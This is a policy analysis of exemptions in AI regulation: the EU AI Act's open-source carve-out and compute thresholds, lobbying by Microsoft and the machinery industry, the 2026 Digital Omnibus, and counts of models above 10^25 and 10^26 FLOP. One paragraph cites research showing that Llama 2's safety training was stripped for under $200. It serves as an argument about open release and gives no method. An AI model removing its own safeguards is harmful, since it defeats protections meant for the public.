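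The exemption applies to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information. The table shows what the exemption changes.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
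| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

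The exemption does not remove any duty to test a model or make it safer, because those duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which do not qualify for the exemption. The compute threshold therefore matters far more for safety. The main loss from the exemption is the technical documentation. The Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category, and the test results in that documentation would help it decide when to do so. For an open model, officials would have to rely more on their own tests, which they can run on the published weights.

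The official reason for the exemption is that open release already makes a model transparent. The Act keeps the two copyright duties because published weights do not reveal a model's training data. That reasoning is sound, and it also applies to test results, which the weights do not reveal either.

Lobbying could also explain this pattern. Authors, publishers and record companies are well organised, and they benefit from the duties that survived. Microsoft and Meta opposed the training-data summary in 2023 and lost. No group as well organised stood to lose from the removal of documentation for regulators. The pattern is consistent with exemptions being narrower where an organised group would lose from them, but the official reason would also explain it.

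Mistral had an interest in the exemption because it published its models' weights, and Wang reports that it discussed standards for open-source AI with members of Parliament in October 2023. Hub France IA, a French AI association, had asked for lighter rules on open-source and research models in March, before Mistral was founded. A staff member of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, says he was responsible for creating the exemption in an earlier job with the EU. He said this in a discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. If he is right, the exemption came partly from inside the EU's institutions, and lobbying registers would not show his role.

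The same discussion describes how an open-source argument can help closed developers. An early draft of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, would have made developers set rules on acceptable uses of their models. The Open Source Initiative objected that nobody can enforce such rules on a model running on someone else's computer. The group would have accepted an exemption limited to open-source models, but the third draft made the rules optional for all developers, including closed ones.

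### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act left several terms undefined. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties began.

A licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It can require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on similar terms. It cannot limit use to research, forbid redistribution or require a separate licence for commercial use. It also cannot require companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences do. The only uses a developer can forbid are those that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, and these limits must be proportionate and must not single out particular groups.

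**Monetisation.** A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, directly or indirectly. That includes charging commercial users while letting academics use the model for free, selling support that the model needs to work, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with a fee or advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A company can keep the exemption and still build a large business by selling optional services or premium versions with extra features, as long as the basic model stays free and usable.

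**Modifiers.** A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer, if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the firm would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 on the change, which would cost about $2.8 million at the price used earlier. It would then have to document only the modification, but if the original model carried systemic risk, it would also take on all the heavier duties. If a firm cannot find out how much computation the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission expected few firms to reach these thresholds at first.

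The guidelines also set the minimum training compute at which a model usually counts as general-purpose and falls under the chapter on models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the Commission raised this minimum from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. At a constant price per FLOP, the cheapest covered training run went from about $14,000 to $140,000. The change probably freed many small developers from every duty in the chapter, but it attracted much less attention than the open-source exemption.

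### Microsoft and the 10^26 threshold

The 2025 paper requesting a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has no named author, but the German Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists it under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The company sent it to the economy ministry in Berlin on June 23, 2025, less than four weeks before the final guidelines came out.

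| Microsoft's request | Result in the July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP | No change |
| Do not count computation used to generate synthetic data | Mostly refused. Developers must count it, even for data they discard, unless the data are public |
| Do not give a firm the heaviest duties for a minor modification | Largely granted, because a firm that adds less than a third of the original computation does not usually become the provider |
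| Count as monetisation only what the original developer earns outside the open-source licence | Partly granted. Optional services are allowed, but several indirect ways of charging count |
| Accept standard licences such as MIT and Apache, and reject Llama 4's licence and RAIL licences, which forbid harmful uses | Partly granted. Limits based on user numbers disqualify a licence, but reasonable safety limits do not |

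Microsoft got some of what it wanted on definitions and nothing on the threshold. It's unclear how much the paper contributed to those gains, since the Commission had consulted the public and other companies could have made the same points. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for its view of licences. It releases its Phi models under the MIT licence, while its competitor Meta uses a licence that Microsoft wanted the EU to reject.

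In its paper, Microsoft asked the German government to support a change that only the Commission could make. On July 30, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Germany may have held this view before it received the paper, so the timing is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced it. In 2023, too, large American companies and governments protecting smaller European ones both wanted lighter duties than Parliament did.

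The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which amends details of a law without a new round of negotiations. Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to do this when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The first is a reason to lower the threshold, and the second is a reason to raise it.

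Whether to raise the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date if legislators wanted to regulate only the few most advanced models at any time. But if the aim was to regulate models that are dangerous in absolute terms, a model as capable as GPT-4 does not become safer because better ones exist. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 at that point would exempt models far more capable than the original GPT-4, which the 10^25 threshold covered.

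The case for raising the threshold also has support outside industry. Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about catastrophic risks, supported a revision and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on other criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate, because better criteria would let the Commission raise the compute threshold and still catch smaller models that are dangerous.

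By April 2026, tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, but the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold remains 10^25, and since August 2 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers give companies whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP a stronger reason to ask for a higher threshold than they had in 2023.

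### For and against exempting open models

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open model without the developer's permission. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a start-up can adapt the model without worrying that its supplier will raise prices or withdraw access. Independent researchers can examine the weights and run experiments that a closed developer might not allow. They can also repeat one another's work years later, because the model does not change.

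Supporters also argue that open models stop a few companies from controlling the technology. A research paper for the European Parliament raised this worry in March 2023. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, describes a July 2026 letter making the same case against limits on open-weight models. Its more than 30 signatories included Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models and Microsoft hosts them, so both would profit from wider use. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but its supporters include wealthy companies as well as volunteers.

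The main argument against an exemption is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, without much loss of ability. The EU's test for modifiers would not cover someone who did this, because a third of that model's original training would cost around $70,000 at the price used earlier, hundreds of times more than the modification. Users can trick closed models into harmful answers too, but the developers of those models can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix the weakness for everyone at once.

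Open releases are also permanent. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the order will not delete copies people have already downloaded. California's legislators met the same problem with the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Regulators have few options after an open release, which is a strong argument for checking powerful open models more carefully beforehand.

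How serious these dangers are depends on what a release adds. If an equally capable open model is already available, another one gives criminals little new. If the new model is the first that can substantially help someone build a weapon, the harm could be large, and duties on later models would come too late to prevent it. It is therefore easy to justify exempting open models well behind the frontier, but hard to justify exempting those at the frontier. The EU's approach roughly follows this distinction if 10^25 FLOP is a good guide to which models are dangerous.

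AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls, proposed in October, cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public through open-source releases or research papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. An export control has little purpose once foreigners can download the technology, but a safety duty can still be useful after release because the developer can keep testing the model, report incidents and warn users.

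## Legislative records: exclusions by sector and use

Some exclusions in the EU AI Act depend on an AI system's purpose or the product that contains it, not on who developed it. Most date from the original law. In 2026 legislators widened one for machinery and refused similar requests for other products, so researchers can compare winners and losers under the same law, as in the tariff studies.

### Military use, national security and research

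The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The exclusion ends if a police force starts using the same system for ordinary investigations.

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems. National governments widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security in the Council's version of December 2022. Parliament's version of June 2023 kept the narrower wording, but the final Act mostly follows the Council's. Governments had a legal argument for the wider exclusion, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. That argument is weaker for a company that sells surveillance software to an intelligence service, since the EU regulates what companies sell in most other markets. Defence contractors also benefit, but their lobbying isn't needed to explain the result,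 because the main beneficiaries, national governments, negotiated the law themselves.

The research exclusion covers systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. It also covers research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, except tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore build a hiring tool in its own laboratory without following the high-risk rules, but must comply with them before selling it. The Commission's draft had no research exclusion. Parliament and the Council each added one, so neither had to persuade the other to accept one.

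### Cars, aircraft and other regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. An AI system that falls under one of these laws counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a *safety component* of the product, and if the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A safety component is a part that protects people or property, or that endangers them when it fails.

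The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, in addition to the duties in those laws. Until 2026, Section A listed twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

Section B includes cars, trains, aircraft and ships' equipment. The Act imposes almost nothing on these products directly. Instead, it amends their safety laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it next writes detailed rules. That phrase leaves the Commission a lot of freedom, and the Act sets no deadline for those rules.

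Section B's approach was already in the 2021 draft, so it was not a late concession. There is also a reasonable case for it. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a paper Denmark, Slovenia and Spain wrote for the 2026 negotiations, points out that Section B laws typically require a public authority to approve a product before sale, as in civil aviation. Section A laws generally rely on certification against technical standards, with the manufacturer legally responsible. An authority that already examines an aircraft's software can add questions about AI to the same examination.

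The separate treatment did not end the complaints. Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, still warned of double regulation for carmakers.

### Article 6(3): providers that exempt themselves

Article 6(3) concerns the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on this list, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

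- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's judgment
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

A tool that sorts job applications by language could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants could not. A tool that summarises each application is harder to classify. It only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries depends heavily on what the tool leaves out. The provider decides whether its system is exempt without needing anyone's approval, and it saves money if it decides that the system is.

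Civil society groups objected to such self-assessment in 2023 and lost, but the Act required providers to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2026 legislators considered ending the registration duty. *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*, a digest by the consultancy iason, reports that the final deal restored it.

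However, the amending law, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, deletes two items from the database entry. One is the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. Outsiders will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but only authorities can ask for the reasoning.

The number of systems that providers will exempt under Article 6(3) is unknown, because the rules on high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. Even then, the database will omit any system whose provider wrongly thinks it falls outside the list of high-risk uses.

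### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Its stated aims were to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). The main proposal was to delay the high-risk duties. According to Agent Liability EU (2026), a website about AI law, these duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 if they were not.

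Several governments preferred fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments from February 2026, in which Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed, and wrote that extending deadlines should remain the main purpose of the package. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

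Parliament wanted a much bigger change. On March 26, 2026, it voted to move all twelve product laws from Section A to Section B. Talks with the Council collapsed over this question in late April, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). On the night of May 6, negotiators reached a deal that moved only machinery to Section B.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament and Council, 2026 | Final law |
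|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed high-risk uses | When standards are ready, at the latest December 2, 2027 | Several governments ask for fixed dates | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in Section A products | When standards are ready, at the latest August 2, 2028 | Several governments ask for fixed dates | August 2, 2028 |
| Product laws in Section A | No transfer to Section B | Parliament asks to move all twelve, and the Council resists | Machinery moves, and eleven laws stay |
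| Registration of self-exempted systems | Remove the duty | Negotiators restore it | Kept, with less information |

The European Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on June 29. The law took effect on July 27. It loosens parts of the Act but also adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

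### Who wanted machinery out

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Their paper was written for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the change. The request also had support outside the machinery industry. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, campaigned to move all twelve laws. Bitkom had argued in June 2025 that the AI Act's burden would fall hardest on industries where Europe was already strong, naming cars, machinery and medical equipment.

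The German government also wanted changes and sent the other governments a position paper in October 2025, a month before the Commission's proposal. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the German proposals dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. After the deal, the Brussels news service Agence Europe quoted a defender of the machinery change who called it "a major battle". She denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained.

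The opponents were numerous and organised. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), which answers their criticisms one by one, names these among others:

- TÜV AI.Lab and the TIC Council, which represent testing and certification companies
- the German Trade Union Confederation, which wrote to the labour minister about people who work alongside machines
- BEUC, the European consumer organisation
- European associations of doctors and hospitals, which were concerned about medical devices
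- parts of the Commission itself.

In April, 32 organisations signed an open letter against the transfer. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposed it within the Council.

The AI Act would make some manufacturers pay certification companies for assessments. DIGITALEUROPE accuses the companies of defending this income, with some justification, but the same interest made them useful opponents. They had staff who could read twelve product laws and report that eleven contained no requirements specific to AI, which people who might be hurt by a faulty machine could not have done for themselves.

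### Double regulation

A maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Both laws require risk assessment and technical documentation, but their definitions differ. The AI Act already let manufacturers combine the paperwork and use a single assessment. DIGITALEUROPE argues that this saved little, because the combined assessment still had to cover every requirement of both laws, including those that overlapped.

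Assessors were also scarce. *Notified bodies*, the organisations that governments authorise to check products before sale, need separate approval to check AI requirements. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to apply for this approval. Manufacturers whose product law lets them certify themselves would have lost that option if they had no official AI standards to follow, and most of those standards did not exist. They would then have needed the same few assessors.

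*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on research with companies, gives the industry some independent support. It found that the AI Act's overlaps with laws on medical devices, machinery and finance caused companies more trouble than the Act itself.

DIGITALEUROPE is less convincing when it says that moving a product to Section B changes only the procedure. It also predicts that costs would "drop dramatically", partly because more manufacturers could assess their own products. That would remove outside checks, which are a safeguard and not just a procedure. Whether products would become less safe depends on how many faults those checks would have found, and neither side estimates that number.

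The final law addresses several of these complaints for the products that stayed in Section A. Existing notified bodies can assess AI requirements for 18 months before they need to apply for the extra approval. A single application can cover both the AI Act and the product law where the product law allows it. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties manufacturers can skip because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Much as the three governments had suggested, these changes reduce duplication without moving a whole industry out of the Act, which weakens the case that machinery had to be moved out.

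### The unions' reply

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so its emergency brake never engages. They want a law that makes manufacturers test such systems properly and keep records that let investigators find the cause. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties yet, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

The comparison by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain shows that the Machinery Regulation lacks much of what the AI Act requires. The regulation does not mention a system for managing training data. It requires manufacturers to take corrective action where the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents, and it asks for a register of complaints where the AI Act requires continuous monitoring after sale.

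The unions are right about these differences, but the gap until August 2028 comes mostly from the general delay. The AI Act's duties for medical devices and toys start on the same date, so until then machinery is no worse off than other products. A worker beside an AI-controlled press would have gained protection in August 2027 under the original timetable. The delay would have removed that year of protection even if machinery had not been moved.

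On August 2, 2028, the AI Act will apply automatically to medical devices. For machinery, protection depends on the Commission writing new rules in time and on neither Parliament nor the Council objecting to them. If the rules are late, the AI Act's duties will not apply to machines as a fallback.

Machinery still got stricter terms than cars and aircraft. The Commission has a deadline, and its rules must "ensure" that the AI Act's requirements are reflected, at a consistent level of protection. They must cover quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The three governments had warned that all of these would disappear. Parliament had wanted to forbid rules that went further than the AI Act, but the final text has no such limit. The opposition could not stop the move, but it seems to have won better replacement rules.

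The list of protections the Commission must carry over omits employers' duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to inform workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. A factory could therefore have to tell staff about software that assigns their shifts, but not about AI that controls the press beside them, unless another law requires it.

### Medical devices and other refused requests

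Medical device makers asked for much the same treatment as machinery. In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision*, the German medical technology association BVMed wanted device law to absorb only the AI requirements it did not already cover. Parliament's position would have moved devices to Section B, but the final law leaves them in Section A.

The refusal may not last. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) supports a transfer to Section B through a separate revision of the EU's device laws. Bitkom adds that some devices could still count as high-risk under the Act's list of uses, which would defeat the purpose of the transfer.

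Toys, lifts and watercraft also stayed. Like medical devices, they can benefit from the mechanism that lets manufacturers skip duplicated duties. Köver reports that BEUC called this mechanism a back door for future deregulation because the Commission can use it without new legislation. The law requires that the product law protect people at least as well and that overall protection not fall, and either Parliament or the Council can block each decision. Officials could still interpret "equivalent" too loosely, since the two laws' requirements will rarely match word for word.

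Changes to definitions gave some products narrower relief. A device that needs an outside check only because of radio interference no longer counts as high-risk for that reason. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. An AI emergency brake should still count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, but Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition further could exclude such brakes.

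In February 2026, Ireland asked for a separate definition of a financial institution and for more consultation if the deadline proved unworkable for banks. The final law adds no such definition and gives banks no later deadline of their own.

### Delays and mid-sized firms

Delay was the easiest relief to get. Medical device makers failed to get out of Section A, but they received an extra year along with everyone else. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025) had asked for at least 24 months. The late standards were a good reason to wait, because a manufacturer cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement before the testing method is settled.

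Postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements also exempts more products from them. The law confirms that the cut-off for older systems moves with the start date, and it applies the cut-off to each type and model, not to each unit sold. A company that sells its first AI-equipped infusion pump in July 2028 can therefore still sell identical pumps in 2035 without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar pump in September 2028 must comply from the start. This gives firms a reason to release products just before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even when a redesign would make them safer. Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

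The omnibus also helps *small mid-caps*, companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. They can now use a simplified form for technical documents, and their maximum fines are lower. For most violations, the limit used to be the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small mid-caps it is now the lower of the two. A company with €100 million in turnover therefore faces at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

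The law's preamble says this should ease a company's growth out of the small-business category. That could matter because the French firms under-reported their workforce to stay below 50 employees. The relief moves the problem to a higher threshold. It is fairly harmless to safety because it leaves the substantive requirements in place, though the lower fines reduce the incentive to follow them.

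None of this satisfied companies for long. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) describes businesses' complaints that the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow and too complicated.

### American exemptions

The American frontier laws have few exclusions by sector because they regulate developers rather than products. Gluck lists New York's exemption for academic research among the differences from California's law. The exemption probably reduces safety little at present, because a university would have to spend around $140 million on one training run before the law could apply to it. The exemption was in the first version of the bill, so it was not a last-minute concession.

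California and New York also have a less visible exclusion for government use in their definitions of catastrophic risk, which leave out lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon is still covered by the law, but its safety framework does not need to address dangers from the military's lawful use of the model. The EU instead exempts military systems from its law, but governments are the main beneficiaries of both approaches.

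Colorado's 2024 AI law offers a closer comparison with the EU's product exclusions. It was written to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. As first enacted, it treated several regulated industries differently:

- **Banks** counted as complying if a regulator already examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict and required regular audits for discrimination.
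- **Insurers** counted as complying if they fell under Colorado's existing insurance law on algorithms and outside data.
- **Health providers** covered by federal privacy law were exempt for AI recommendations that a professional had to act on, if the system was not high-risk.

Colorado's 2024 law required equivalent protection in its exemption for banks, as the EU's new mechanism for duplicated duties does. It exempted insurers on the assumption that existing law was sufficient. The legislature later reopened the law and postponed its start from February to June 2026, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what these industries could win than of their present duties.

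### What the successful requests had in common

The table compares the main European requests. An exclusion that legislators granted in weaker form still counts as a success.

| Request | Existing safety rules | Organised opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude defence and national security | National rules | Civil liberties groups | Granted |
| Move machinery to Section B | Machinery Regulation | Unions, consumer groups, certification companies, three governments | Granted, with replacement rules due in 2028 |
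| Move medical devices to Section B | Strict device laws | Doctors, hospitals, consumer groups, certification companies, three governments | Refused in the omnibus |
| Move toys, lifts and other products | Separate product laws | Consumer groups, certification companies, three governments | Refused, with possible relief from duplicated duties |
| Separate definition for financial institutions | Bank supervision | None known | Refused |

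All twelve product groups already had their own safety laws, so having an existing regulator does not distinguish the industries that won exemptions from those that did not. If legislators had exempted the industries with the strictest laws first, medical devices would have been among the best candidates, since their makers must already provide clinical evidence and monitor products after sale. However, the Machinery Regulation is unusually recent and already requires outside checks on safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour, so legislators may have thought it easier to adapt.

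Organised opposition predicts how far an exclusion went better than it predicts who got one. Machinery left the Act's direct rules even though unions, consumer groups and certification companies opposed the move. But Parliament had asked to move twelve laws and got only one, with a deadline and a list of duties to replace. This partly supports the prediction that a carve-out will be narrower when an organised group stands to lose, though the test isn't clean because both sides were strong. Doctors and hospitals may have kept medical devices under the direct rules, since they buy and use the products and could speak for patients with some authority.

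National industrial interest fits the outcome for machinery well, but Bitkom described medical equipment as a European strength in almost the same words, so a powerful industry was evidently not enough by itself. Machinery seems to have differed because a large government, Germany's, had raised its problem before the negotiations began. Parliament was willing to move every product, while the Council was much more reluctant. Germany's concerns about machinery overlapped with Parliament's position, which made it a natural place to compromise. This explanation also fits the defence exclusion, which governments wanted for themselves.

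The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes largely from one industry's success. The Council's internal records would help to test it, especially if they showed whether Germany pushed as hard for medical devices and lost. The separate revision of the device laws could also test it. If medical devices move to Section B while their makers' arguments stay the same and doctors remain opposed, the governments' positions in the Council should show whether a new sponsor made the difference.

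## Coverage counts: what the exemptions leave out

Machinery was one of twelve product laws that the European Parliament wanted to move out of the AI Act's direct rules, but nobody knows what share of the danger from AI products left with it. The share of laws or firms exempted can be very different from the share of risk exempted. Suppose that 100 developers train AI models and the ten largest account for 95% of the expected harm. A threshold that exempts the other 90 still leaves 95% of the expected harm under the law. Now suppose instead that criminals prefer one developer's model to every other, and that this model accounts for 60% of the expected harm. Exempting that developer would exempt only 1% of firms but leave at least 60% of the expected harm outside the law.

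### Measuring hollowing out

A count of exempt firms is therefore a poor measure of how much a law has been weakened. A better measure multiplies the share of the risk that the law covers by the share of that risk that its duties prevent. If a law covers 95% of the risk and its duties prevent a fifth of what they cover, it prevents 19% of the expected harm. If legislators keep that scope but weaken the duties until they prevent only 8% of what they cover, the law prevents 7.6% of the harm. If they instead keep the full duties but exempt half of the risk, it prevents 10%. Weak duties can thus do more damage than a wide exemption, and a count of exempt firms doesn't measure that damage. SB 53, for example, lost its audits and nine tenths of its maximum fine before it passed.

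The multiplication is right only if people stay with the model they have, but someone planning a crime can switch. Say 100 people a year try to use AI for a serious attack, 95 of them with covered models, and the safeguards on those models stop all 95. If 40 of those people then download an exempt model that is good enough, the law has stopped 55 attacks. Carbon pricing raises a similar worry, that factories will move abroad to escape it. Switching matters much less for accidents inside an AI laboratory, because a rival's exempt model does not make a covered developer's own model harder to control.

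Nobody has measured the share of catastrophic risk that comes from exempt models, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as how many models exceed a threshold and how well the exempt ones do on tests of dangerous skills.

### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has tried to list every public model above 10^25 FLOP. It searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and the most downloaded open models, and found 33, but could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate).

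Many of these estimates are rough. Epoch infers training computation from benchmark scores when a developer gives too little information. When it tested this method on models whose computation it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. If that is too low by the same factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

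The list stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models from May 2026 adds Grok 4, at a speculative 5 × 10^26, but has no figures for that year's main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), such gaps are growing because developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and the most capable systems are the least transparent. Outsiders therefore can't reliably count the models that California's law covers today.

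The true number above 10^26 FLOP is surely larger than three. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the earlier price of about $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, 1.4% of that would pay for a training run at the threshold. Most of the money probably goes to serving customers and running experiments, but large developers have very likely spent that much on training at least one recent model.

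Forecasters expected the number of models above compute thresholds to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its range for 2027 was 10 to 80, depending mostly on investment and on how many developers stay near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave medians of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If Epoch's median projection grew at a steady rate, it would reach roughly 120 models above 10^26 by then, about 50% more.

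Secrecy could account for the whole gap between the three known models and the forecast of ten. There is one hint of slower growth. Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25, a seventh of its figure for Grok-3, released six months earlier. If developers are finding ways to improve their models with less compute, fewer models will cross 10^26 than a projection from past training runs implies.

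### Developers that pass one test and fail the other

The 33 models come from 12 developers. Nine belong to groups with well over $500 million in yearly revenue: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (which bought the social network X in 2025), ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection probably had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025.

| Group | Known count | Main uncertainty |
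|---|---|---|
| Public models above 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025 | Another 22 might qualify, and there is no full count since |
| Public models above 10^26 FLOP | 3 by the end of 2025 | Developers of the newest models do not publish the figure |
| Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP | 12 by mid-2025 | Same as for the models |
| Of those, developers above $500 million in revenue | 9 | Private companies' accounts |
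| Developers above 10^26 FLOP but below $500 million | None known | A well-funded laboratory with few sales could be one |

The last row matters most for the revenue threshold. That threshold does not seem to have exempted anyone, although California's legislature argued over it for a whole summer. None of the three smaller developers on Epoch's list had a model above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute threshold had already excluded them. The developer most likely to be exempt is a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing, and it would still have to meet California's lighter duties.

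This would change if legislators lowered the compute threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, the revenue test would decide whether developers like Mistral and Zhipu had to write a safety framework. The revenue test does the public almost no harm today, but a sensible update to the compute threshold could make it the law's biggest exemption.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / r^t after t years. A reasonable starting assumption is r = 3.

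A more recent figure comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports the company's estimate that its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. One company's account of its own progress is weak evidence for a whole industry, but the figure is close to the usual assumption.

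| Years since the law set its threshold | Needed for the same ability, at a threefold yearly fall | At a 2.5-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

At either rate, by early 2028 a developer will need about a tenth of the computation to match the capability of a model that California's law only just covered when Governor Newsom signed it.

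Actual models have diverged from the thresholds even faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

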